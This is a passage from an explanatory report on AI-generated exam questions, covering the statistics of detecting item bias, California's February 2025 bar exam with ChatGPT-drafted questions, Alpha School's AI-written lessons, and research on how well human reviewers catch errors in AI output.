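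The Polish team tested about 95 items in each subject, and the strict correction for so many tests lowers the chance of detecting the gap to about 4%. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 930 people from each group to answer every item. The gap is harder to detect when the disadvantaged group is a minority. If only 30 of the 300 pupils belonged to that group, the statistical test would detect the gap about 18% of the time even without the correction. Exams in use, such as the California bar exam, can supply many more answers, but by then a scored item has already affected people's results.

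A larger sample does not help if a disadvantage runs through the whole test. Suppose that the wording makes every item 0.4 harder for one group. The exponent in the model then contains

α(θ − (β + 0.4)) = α((θ − 0.4) − β).

The right-hand side describes a person for whom the items are no harder than for anyone else, but whose ability is 0.4 lower. The two cases produce the same answers. If researchers estimate ability from this test, they will place everyone in the disadvantaged group 0.4 too low and compare them with less able people from the other group, so every item will seem fair. On a test of 40 items with α = 1 and β = 0, an average member of the disadvantaged group would lose about four points, and the analysis would find no DIF.

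If the disadvantage affects only half of the items, the estimates of ability will be about 0.2 too low. The affected items will then appear 0.2 harder for the group, and the fair ones 0.2 easier. In the Polish trial, half of the items were generated, and the team estimated ability from both halves together. A disadvantage common to all the generated items would therefore have appeared at about half its true size, as dozens of gaps that were each too small to detect. Adding up the gaps across all the generated items would be a more sensitive test.

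Researchers can instead match people on a measure from outside the test, such as course marks or an earlier exam. This works only if the outside measure is not biased in the same way. For example, if both tests use needlessly complicated English, matching on one will hide the unfairness of the other.

DIF analysis also covers only the groups that researchers choose to compare and manage to recruit. The Polish pupils reported how many books they had at home, a common indicator of family background, but the DIF analysis compared only boys and girls. Interviewers had instructions to leave out children who could not take part because of a disability or because Polish was not their first language. Wordy or unclear items are most likely to disadvantage these children.

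Some harm does not affect people's answers. A passage about a fatal illness may distress a test taker who still answers every question correctly, and a stereotype may offend people without lowering their scores.

### Language models as stand-in test takers

Reliable trials need many people, so some researchers have language models answer the items instead. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) tries to predict DIF from an item's wording, but it still trains its models on items whose DIF is known from people's answers.

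Simulated answers are not yet a good substitute for people's answers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten language models consistently underestimated how hard 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil were for people. Simulated test takers also differ too little from one another. If nearly all of them answer an easy item correctly, it is hard to estimate exactly how easy the item is.

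Simulated respondents are also unreliable for finding DIF. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude fill in a depression questionnaire as people with different demographic profiles. The models' answers showed DIF by gender, but in a different pattern from human data. A test maker who relied on such a simulation could remove fair items and keep unfair ones.

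## Generated questions in use: the California bar exam and Alpha School

ChatGPT wrote 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on California's February 2025 bar exam, which helps decide who can practise law in the state. Of those 29 questions, 23 counted towards people's scores. Records of the case are unusually detailed because the California Supreme Court demanded statistics on the questions and state lawmakers ordered an audit.

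### How ChatGPT came to write part of a bar exam

The State Bar of California, the public body that licenses lawyers, had long used multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit. The State Bar wanted to offer a remote exam, mainly to save money, but the NCBE does not allow them. In August 2024 the State Bar hired the company Kaplan to write new questions. In *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the California State Auditor points out that this left six months to write and check them, whereas the NCBE may take up to three years.

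Kaplan's contract covered seven subjects but did not list the topics within each. The State Bar also supplied questions from its exam for first-year law students, which covers contracts, criminal law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Kaplan wrote few questions in those three subjects, and the first-year questions missed several topics that the bar exam has to cover. State Bar staff noticed the gap in October 2024, when they began working out how many questions each topic needed. They assumed Kaplan had no time to fill it and turned to ACS Ventures, the contractor that analysed the State Bar's exams statistically.

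ACS had already written 14 questions with ChatGPT for a trial exam in November. The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition from April 2025, describes the method. ACS wrote prompts for the topics it had been given, ran them through ChatGPT (the petition does not name the version) and edited the drafts into a standard structure. ACS did not check the questions for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Eleven of the 14 trial questions did well enough to go into the real exam, along with 18 new ones.

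Kaplan's contract required people to write the questions, allowed AI only for improving them, and required Kaplan to disclose any use of AI. ACS's contract, which was for statistical services, had no such terms.

The head of admissions and a lawyer in her office discussed AI drafting with ACS as early as May 2024. Nobody told the executive director, the State Bar's board or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which determines the exam's content. Nobody now at the State Bar could tell the auditors who had decided to use AI. The State Bar disclosed the AI drafting after the exam in a news release, which ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam drafted by non-lawyers with AI help* covered. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reports that the court's justices had not known either and asked for an explanation.

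### How the generated questions performed

After the exam, ACS analysed the answers of the 3,886 people who took the multiple-choice section. It flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, questions on which test takers chose only one or two of the options, and questions with low or negative discrimination, which fail to separate stronger from weaker test takers. The table combines the auditors' figures with the State Bar's count of removed questions.

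| Source | Questions | Flagged for performance | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, through ACS | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
| First-year exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

If generated questions were no more likely to be flagged than the others, a gap as wide as the one in the third column would appear in fewer than one in a thousand exams. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Removal is also a poor measure of quality, because the State Bar kept 19 flagged questions, seven of them generated, partly so that the exam still covered every topic. It also removed eight unflagged questions, either because of doubts about their legal accuracy or to balance the subjects.

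The State Bar told the court that, among the questions that counted, average discrimination was 0.18 for the generated questions, 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for those from the first-year exam. Its petition also lists the values for the removed questions. Including them widens the gap, lowering the average to about 0.13 for the generated questions and about 0.18 for each of the other two sources.

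The difference was largest in criminal law and procedure, where ACS flagged 8 of the 14 generated questions and 1 of the 15 others. Almost everyone (96%) answered two of the generated questions correctly, and four had negative discrimination. ACS flagged none of the six generated questions in civil procedure, evidence and property law.

A lack of trial runs doesn't explain the gap. Eleven of the 29 generated questions had been through the November trial, compared with 24 of the other 171, and the State Bar had picked them because they did well there.

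A better explanation may be who worked on the questions. Kaplan's attorneys wrote, edited and reviewed theirs in several rounds, then revised them after comments from the State Bar's reviewers. ACS specialises in measurement, and no lawyer saw its questions until they reached those reviewers. The generated questions also filled gaps in the exam, so they often covered different topics, and those topics may have been harder to write about. The table therefore compares ways of producing questions that differ in more than the use of ChatGPT. The Hong Kong study of emergency medicine questions was a fairer comparison, because the model and the specialists had the same guides and reviewers.

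The rushed schedule affected every source, though the State Bar asked for most of the generated questions last. The auditors wrote that using AI "was not inherently problematic" but criticised the State Bar for doing it without a clear process and without its leaders knowing. They concluded that allowing ACS to use AI had increased the risk of performance issues, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the absence of lawyers.

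### Were the generated questions false?

Shortly before the exam, the State Bar's legal expert identified six questions that might contain legal errors. According to the petition, Kaplan had written four and the other two came from the first-year exam, so none was generated by a language model.

This is weak evidence that ChatGPT got the law right. If six doubtful questions were scattered at random among the 200, there would be about a 39% chance that none of them were among the 29 generated ones. The expert also worked alone and under time pressure, so he may have overlooked errors.

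Some of the statistics do resemble those of a question with a wrong answer key. On one generated criminal law question, 34% of test takers chose the answer counted as correct and 50% chose another, and the question's discrimination was −0.15. A wrong key can make discrimination negative, but so can a second defensible answer or wording that misleads people who know the law well. The expert had raised no legal doubt about this question or the other five generated questions with negative discrimination.

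A low percentage of correct answers is, on its own, weaker evidence that a question is flawed. The State Bar counted another generated criminal law question that only 18% of test takers answered correctly and for which 56% chose the same wrong option. Its discrimination was 0.14, which means that stronger test takers tended to get it right more often, as expected for a hard question with a correct answer key.

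Some test takers complained that questions had several correct answers. The State Bar argued in its petition that even questions with "multiple correct response options" do not harm the exam's reliability, which measures how consistently it ranks people. That may be true of this exam, which had 171 scored questions and a reliability of 0.89 out of 1. But an exam with a few false keys can still have high reliability, and that doesn't help a test taker who chose a correct answer and got no mark for it.

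### A review that ended after the printing

Panels of lawyers and law school staff, 17 people in all, read every question before the exam. They checked whether it was accurate, free of bias and suitable for a new lawyer, without knowing who had written it. ACS wrote some of the questions, ran the panels and later analysed how the questions performed. Hiding the source gave some protection against favouritism, but the State Bar acknowledged that giving one contractor so many roles increased the risk of a perceived conflict of interest.

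The California State Auditor checked how the panels had judged the 29 questions that the State Bar later left unscored. The panels had found issues in 17 and passed the other 12. Only six of the unscored questions were generated, and it is a coincidence that the generated questions also number 29.

The auditors treat this as a sign of a weak review and report only a limited correlation between the reviewers' judgements and the decision to remove a question. The figure of 12 alone doesn't show much. The eight unscored questions without statistical flags include some that the State Bar dropped only to balance the subjects, which a panel could hardly have foreseen. The auditors also do not report how many of the 171 scored questions the panels criticised. If the panels found issues in 59% of those too, their verdicts were useless for predicting removal, but if they found issues in only 10%,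 the verdicts were quite informative.

After the panels, one expert edited the questions and checked their answer keys in all seven subjects. The NCBE uses two independent experts for each subject, or 14 in total. Twenty-three questions from the November trial skipped the California expert's editing because staff believed there was no time. The State Bar then left the wording of these questions unchanged so that the trial statistics would still apply, and it used the questions as a benchmark for the rest of the exam.

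The expert finally read all 200 questions together 12 days before the exam. Besides the six with possible legal errors, two of which had not gone through the editing stage, he found 60 that needed small corrections to wording or grammar. The State Bar had already printed the exam and loaded it onto the testing platform, so it corrected none of them.

His warning almost failed to affect the scoring too, because ACS had chosen 175 questions to score before the State Bar told it about the six. ACS then removed the four that were among the 175, leaving 171 scored questions.

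The State Bar assured the court in April 2025 that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam. For the 23 questions that skipped editing, the only expert review was that final reading, when nobody could change them any more. According to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025), then-executive director Leah Wilson admitted that the agency had not copy-edited the questions and that she had learned of typos from Reddit. The auditors describe a grammar and style check by the admissions office, but if it took place, it missed many errors.

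### Pass rates and groups of test takers

About 65% of test takers passed, almost twice the usual share for a February exam. The rate was high because of special measures taken after the testing platform failed badly, not because ChatGPT had made the exam easy. More than half of those who answered a survey reported crashes. ACS estimated that only about 36% would have passed without the measures.

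The largest measure was a lower pass mark. A panel had concluded that a minimally competent lawyer should answer 129 of the 171 scored questions correctly. ACS's psychometrician recommended 120, based partly on results from earlier years, and the Committee of Bar Examiners lowered this to 114 because of the disruption. The State Bar also estimated scores for missing answers and marked some written work more generously. Because of these adjustments, the final pass rate is weak evidence of the quality of the questions.

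It also does not show whether the generated questions were fair. The State Bar of California's *General Statistics Report February 2025 California Bar Exam* (2025) gives pass rates by race and gender for the whole exam. Among first-time takers of the general exam, 81% of White test takers passed, compared with 60% of Black, 57% of Asian and 53% of Latino test takers.

Differences in training probably account for part of these gaps. Among first-time takers, 94% of those already licensed in another US state passed, compared with 48% of those licensed abroad. Among people retaking the exam after attending California law schools accredited by the American Bar Association, the pass rates of all four racial groups were between 73% and 76%. These similar rates don't rule out bias in particular questions, because a single question that hinders one group has little effect on a pass rate based on 171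 questions and several essays.

A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis could find such questions, but the statistics report, the petition and the audit do not include one. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points on one question takes roughly 930 people per group, by the estimate given earlier for the Polish trial. The general exam had enough White (1,035) and Asian (1,085) test takers for this, and even more men and women. It had only 304 Black test takers, so an analysis could have missed a gap of that size for them.

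### What California changed

On 2 May 2025 the Supreme Court approved the lower pass mark and ordered the State Bar to use the NCBE's questions again in July. The court was still "concerned over the process used to draft those questions", including the undisclosed use of AI, even though the State Bar had reported that enough of the questions were reliable, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025).

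In June 2025, the Committee of Bar Examiners approved a plan to recruit 21 legal experts, three for each subject. It also set minimum qualifications for panel members, which the court approved that December. Since November 2025, staff have needed the board's approval to use AI in drafting bar exam questions.

When the audit appeared in July 2026, the State Bar still had no rule requiring staff to tell its leaders about major changes to how it develops the exam. The auditors recommended such a rule, along with a standard review of all questions, whatever their source, with enough time to make corrections before the exam. They also recommended that the State Bar separate writing questions from reviewing and scoring them. The State Bar agreed to all the recommendations. It has also asked the court to adopt the NCBE's new national exam from July 2028. If the court agrees, the State Bar might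 stop writing multiple-choice questions altogether.

### Lessons at Alpha School

Alpha School is a network of American private schools that charge up to $65,000 a year and where pupils learn largely from software. In 2026 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported that AI was generating faulty lesson plans for the network. The journalist, Emanuel Maiberg, relied on former employees and leaked company documents, according to which the lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". WFAE's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) reports that Maiberg also found illogical multiple-choice questions.

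Alpha said in a statement to the broadcaster that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology, handling of student privacy and approach to AI tools.

Alpha's internal documents are better evidence than an outsider's impression, since the company had little reason to exaggerate its faults in them. But a company that checks its lessons will record bad ones, including some that it may have corrected before pupils saw them. The published accounts do not establish what share of the lessons was faulty or whether pupils learned less. "Illogical" is also vague, since it could mean that a question had no correct option or only that its wrong options were silly.

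Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, a summary of the investigation, mentions an accusation that Alpha used AI to check whether AI-generated material was suitable. If so, the checks may have missed the writing model's errors, as happened in the Polish project when GPT-4o accepted its own impossible question about multiples of 4.

A supporter of Alpha's approach told Scientific American that software can spread better teaching to every classroom at once, whereas human teachers vary widely in quality. The magazine replied that mistakes spread just as easily. A school can also correct a faulty lesson everywhere at once, if someone notices the mistake. On the bar exam, thousands of answers to the same questions showed which questions worked badly. A false sentence in a lesson usually produces no such evidence, and if the model that wrote the lesson also writes a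 question about it, the answer key may repeat the mistake.

### Which cases become public

Both cases came to light through unusual events. California's lawmakers ordered the audit because of the exam's problems, above all its technical failures, and the statistics on individual questions became public because the Supreme Court asked about AI. The Alpha investigation depended on a leak. Auditors and journalists would probably not have looked into an exam whose generated questions worked well, or one whose faults nobody noticed.

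The California figures lack a proper benchmark because the NCBE does not publish performance data for its questions. Nobody outside the NCBE can tell how unusual it is for 20% of an exam's questions to be flagged. The auditors also could not determine how reliable the State Bar's tracking data were, and they warn that this may affect the precision of their numbers, though not their conclusions.

Errors in ordinary classrooms leave even less of a record. If a teacher makes a quiz with AI and its answer key is wrong, a pupil may point it out and the teacher may fix it on the spot, or nobody may notice. Either way, the error is unlikely to reach an auditor or a newspaper, so the number of published incidents cannot show how common such errors are.

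## What human review misses and how it can be organised

Almost everyone who studies generated questions recommends that a person check them before use. California's bar exam had such a check, but poorly performing questions still reached test takers. The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou, who has tested how well teachers correct wrong marks, says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". In the experiments that do test it, researchers mostly plant errors in marks, explanations or advice, so applying the results to exam questions takes some inference.

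### Fluent text gives no warning

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can judge only how well the material is written, and language models write well. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with degrees and teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos. The narration of one video wrongly placed DNA copying in prophase I, an early stage of meiosis; cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel, the team's program for rating videos with a language model, flagged the error. The study did not require the raters to know biology, so they resembled teachers checking material outside their subject.

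Some errors are so obvious that a student would notice them and move on. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines generated feedback on statistics exams, mentions a comment that added birds and fish to a question about owning dogs or cats. But six other comments discussed two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, without mentioning that Spearman's also suits ranked data. A student who is still learning the difference has no reason to doubt such an explanation.

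Li, Song and colleagues built a statistics chatbot for *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025) and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems. But a learner had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

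Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the drop in accuracy suggests that many believed what they read. The design was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Some participants said they saw no need to check an answer that agreed with what they already knew, a rule that works for experts but not for beginners.

Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report the errors, and accuracy fell further among women and among people who knew less statistics. A false explanation can therefore also be unfair, even if every student receives the same one.

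Constant errors may do less harm than occasional ones. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave learners twelve mathematics problems. They randomly assigned the 252 learners to get feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to get no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and spent longer thinking about them. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time made no significant gain. Current models are wrong far less than half the time, so readers have even less reason to be suspicious.

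Human checkers can miss errors, so their error counts can be too low. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and flagged factual errors in only five of the 3,617 messages it drafted. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the tutors caught only 15% of the messages with errors, the true number would have been about 33, or under 1% of all messages.

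### A supplied answer changes how people check

Reviewers usually see a question with its answer already marked, often with a rationale. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how an existing judgement affects the person checking it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers needed only to count. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved 2. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

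When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as AI's. These raw averages differ by 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% is based on a regression, which puts the difference at 0.30 points. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points too harsh, so roughly half of that error remained under either label. For anyone organising a review, this remaining error may matter more than the effect of the AI label. The experiment cannot show how much of it the 5 caused, because every teacher saw a 5.

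Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability and sense of responsibility. But teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague in both scenarios, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, though a school might well pick these teachers to check its generated material.

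Dong and colleagues also planted errors by changing 26 of their program's scores for the videos by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters to verify the program's scores and not copy them. The raters disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with roughly correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the raters often disagreed with one another, so catching a wrong score was probably harder than catching a wrong answer to a sum.

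People may also try less hard. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction from an AI system. An answer key presents every answer as certain, because it gives no probabilities. But the participants also gave the predictions too little weight, so the experiment does not support the idea that people blindly believe machines.

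*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports that teachers who classified exam questions by the kind of thinking required tended to follow a model's suggestions, and that this made them more accurate. The model was right 95% of the time. A reviewer who trusts such a model will do well on average but will still pass most of its errors, which the review is meant to catch.

None of these experiments planted a wrong answer key in a test item, but item reviewers work under similar conditions. Lambert and Jones (2025), in *STEM item generation*, had GPT-4o write sets of 100 multiple-choice questions for an introductory biology course. Lambert checked the facts, and then a colleague who could see ChatGPT's answers and rationales checked them separately. They agreed on the accuracy of every item and found some mistakes, including a question in the first set that attributed activation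 energy to an enzyme instead of a reaction. But agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence when both have read the same rationale than when each has solved the question.

### Recognising a flaw and predicting its effect

A reviewer who knows that the Eras Tour was a series of concerts may not notice that a question depends on knowing it. Adding reviewers who also know this will not help much. This is plausible, but it has less direct evidence than the influence of a supplied answer, and one older study suggests the opposite.

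In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, Engelhard and colleagues (1999) trained 39 members of a working review committee and gave them 75 items whose flaws the researchers already knew. The flaws fell into eight cultural categories, such as unfairly favouring men or women, and eight technical ones, such as factual errors. The reviewers' accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and they judged cultural flaws more accurately than technical ones.

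That is encouraging, particularly for fairness review, but accuracy can overstate how well reviewers find flaws. If 5% of items are faulty, a reviewer who passes every item is 95% accurate. The reviewers also had a list of flaws to look for, and flaws that fit neatly into a category may be easier to spot than those in real drafts.

It is harder to predict which items will show differential item functioning (DIF). American researchers have compared reviewers' judgments with test takers' answers since at least 1990 and have generally found weak agreement. Duolingo also found DIF in items that had already passed its fairness review. Some specialists conclude that reviewers can judge whether an item is fair but cannot tell whether it is biased, and advise asking them both questions.

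The two bodies of research are compatible. A reviewer can recognise that a reference to golf is irrelevant to an English test without knowing whether it will lower anyone's score. She may object to an item on which all groups do equally well, and approve one in which an ordinary-looking word lowers one group's scores for reasons nobody foresaw. Review is therefore better suited to enforcing rules about content than to predicting differences in how groups will score.

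Reviewers may be more useful after statistics have identified which items to examine. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, compared English- and French-speaking pupils on translated Canadian tests in mathematics and social studies. They used three statistical methods to flag items with DIF, then examined what the flagged items meant. The statistical step needs answers from many people, so this approach cannot replace a review before the first trial.

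### Bias that no single item reveals

Suppose a test has 50 word problems about people at work, and the engineer, doctor or manager is a man in 45 of them. A reviewer who reads the problems one by one has nothing to object to, because any one of the 45 would be fine in a balanced test.

The arrangement of information affects how easily people detect discrimination, as a 1994 experiment on pay shows. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* gave participants the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an imaginary company that underpaid one sex. Participants easily saw the discrimination when the better-qualified sex earned less within a single department, but found it harder to see when no department showed such a reversal.

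The biology questions from GPT-4o contained a pattern of this kind. In the first set of 100, the correct answer was C in 57 cases, B in 31, A in 9 and D in 3. A student who always chose C would have scored 57%, compared with about 25% on a test with evenly spread answers. Both reviewers could have approved every question without noticing the pattern. Lambert and Jones noticed it while checking the set and then counted the answers.

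They found other patterns by sorting the questions by topic. When they asked for culturally responsive questions, the share about ecology, farming, plants and food rose from 26% to 70%, and problems on inheritance disappeared. Many questions attached a nationality to an unrelated point. For example, a mention of a Palestinian engineer's green roofs was followed by a question about how plants save water. One such question is clumsy, but a whole test of them associates most of the world with herbs and crops and leaves out much of the course.

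The account used may matter too. Lambert's own ChatGPT account, which she had used mainly for coding and editing, produced eight questions on evolution in the first set, while an account the team had fed far-right news and opinion produced none. However, the team ran each prompt only once per account, and a model's output varies from run to run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Experience gives teachers limited protection against such patterns. Education Week (2025) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, tested four AI assistants for teachers, including Google's Gemini in Google Classroom. The assistants could produce biased output based on what they inferred about a student's race or background. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that veteran teachers might be equipped to spot such problems but that novices might not. Experience probably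 does help teachers spot a crude stereotype, but probably not differences between plans like those in the Khanmigo experiment.

An easy remedy is to tabulate the keys, topics, names, places and occupations for the whole test and compare them with what the course or the population would suggest.

### How many faults get through

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 items are faulty and that a reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones. She finds 30 of the 50 and misses 20. If she also objects to 10% of the 950 sound items, she sends back 95 of them along with the 30 faulty ones. Of the 875 items that pass, 2.3% are faulty, so a time-consuming review has cut the share of faulty items by about half.

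Let q be the share of faults that a reviewer misses, here 0.4. A second reviewer who is equally good, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, reduces the share that both miss to q², or 0.16. That leaves 8 faulty items. More generally,

share missed by both = q² + ρq(1 − q),

where ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. If ρ is 0, the misses are independent. If ρ is 1, the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed and contributes nothing.

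Reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same faults. Suppose 25 of the 50 faults are factual and 25 are cultural, and every reviewer is a subject specialist who catches 90% of the factual faults but only 30% of the cultural ones. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. The table shows how many faulty items remain on average.

| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | Specialists with the same strengths | Identical misses |
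|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 20 |

With two specialists, almost all of the remaining faults are cultural. Suppose the second specialist is replaced by a reviewer with the opposite strengths, who catches 90% of the cultural faults and 30% of the factual ones. She is no better overall than the specialist she replaces, but the new pair leaves only 3.5 faulty items, nearly as few as three reviewers with independent misses.

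Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many faults they both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking one sample of animals and counting how many turn up in a second. If each reviewer finds 30 faults and 18 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18, or 50. Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. The two specialists would find 22 or 23 faults in common, which gives an estimate of about 40, ten too few.

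People tend to overlook this kind of dependence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists treated their own information and an AI system's predictions as statistically independent when they were not. A teacher who agrees with a model's answer key may likewise count this as two independent opinions, although she and the model may have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks.

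The 60% in this example is an assumption. If reviewers caught 44% of faults, the rate at which Dong and colleagues' raters caught wrong scores, 28 of the 50 would remain. A testing organisation can measure its own rate by adding items with known faults to the review pile and counting how many its reviewers catch. This is one way to calibrate human review, as Moore and Diana (2026) call for in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*.

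### Remedies with and without evidence

If reviewers solve a question before seeing its key, the supplied answer can't influence them while they work out their own, which is when it could do the most harm. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends the same principle for AI in general, with the system's decision held back until the end. To test this directly, researchers could give faulty items to two groups of reviewers and show only one group the key from the start.

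The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Dong and colleagues' raters scored every video before they saw the program's scores. Where the program's score was a planted error, they changed only 21% of their 312 ratings, and only about 11 moved towards the planted score. Scoring first may have protected them from the program's errors, though no comparison group saw the program's scores first. It may also have made them reluctant to change their scores, since they changed just 17% of their ratings when the program was right.

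Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, included a group that worked without AI. In three experiments, participants diagnosed an imaginary disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in pictures, a task that people can do well unaided. The AI advice was systematically wrong in one direction. A warning about AI errors made people less likely to adopt this bias, and telling them the system was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But in the third experiment, people who were warned and had the AI advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

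A warning is therefore worth giving but does not replace an independent judgement. Megalokonomou told Monash University that teachers also need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a training programme, but its value is unknown until someone tests it.

The form of the model's explanation may also help. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners detected faulty logic more often when a chatbot gave shorter answers. When a chatbot always expressed uncertainty, fewer learners adopted its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If the same holds for reviewers, a long rationale under each answer key makes errors harder to spot, and a doubtful tone on every item would soon become uninformative.

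Using several subject experts is standard advice, and the calculation shows why it should work. But the number of readers matters less than what they know. Twelve raters all missed the error about DNA, which one biologist would probably have caught. The national body for bar examiners uses two experts per subject, which sounds sensible, but nobody has published how many faults the second expert catches.

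The example of opposite strengths supports, in principle, Duolingo's untested advice to choose reviewers as diverse as the test takers. But a diverse panel cannot replace the subject check. Non-native English speakers may well notice an idiom that native speakers overlook, yet in the first chatbot experiment they were less likely than native speakers to report factual errors.

Pretesting items without counting them toward scores has the best evidence behind it, because it has caught faults that reviewers missed. In the Polish trial, it exposed two items with negative discrimination that experienced teachers had approved. *Tell Me Who Your Students Are* (2025) compares generated and human-written questions using both instructors' ratings and students' answers. Three instructors gave both kinds similar ratings. The analysis of students' answers gave a more systematic comparison, but it covered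 a small number of questions. Pretesting still tends to miss moderate DIF in small groups and false sentences that no question depends on.

California's auditors recommended that different people write and evaluate questions. This advice rests more on common sense than on experiments, and a teacher working alone cannot follow it. *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation* (Burke, 2025) describes how one instructor in Switzerland used o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to write versions of two business exams. He set the limits, reviewed each draft and recorded every change. He corrected vague time periods and a threshold that left no data to analyse. The record makes his corrections easy to audit, but it omits any errors he overlooked.

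Hiding who or what wrote the material is easier and has some experimental support, since teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI. The effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, so hiding the source will not always matter. Reviewers who prompted the model themselves will know where the questions came from, but colleagues can review each other's questions instead.

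Corrected items also need checking, because rewording a distractor to make it less obviously wrong can make it true. Someone should solve each corrected item again from scratch. Moore and Diana describe the evidence on revising flawed items as mixed and want researchers to judge revisions by their results.

### What professional standards and the law require

In the United States, the main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME publishes with the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association. Under the 2014 edition, test developers should keep construct-irrelevant characteristics from affecting scores and document how they develop, review and try out items. The review should include statistical analysis, expert judges or both. Developers who use expert judges should record the judges' qualifications,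 relevant experience and demographic characteristics, and the training and instructions they receive.

These standards set requirements for the process, so a developer can meet them without knowing what share of faults the experts catch. The wording "or both" also allows a test that only experts have checked. The standards apply to questions from any source, including those drafted by a model. ETS's fairness guidelines cover content in more detail and list the barriers of knowledge, emotion and physical access that reviewers should look for. They deal with fairness, so someone still has to check the answer key.

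The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems meant to decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. Writing questions is not on the list, so a chatbot that drafts items for a teacher to check and mark is probably not high-risk. A product that writes questions, marks the answers and uses the results to choose the next lesson probably is, because it evaluates learning outcomes.

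For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight and mentions that overseers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. Their results suggest that awareness alone is not enough.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, so anyone planning around the start date should check which version is in force.

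## Automatic checks for unfair and false questions

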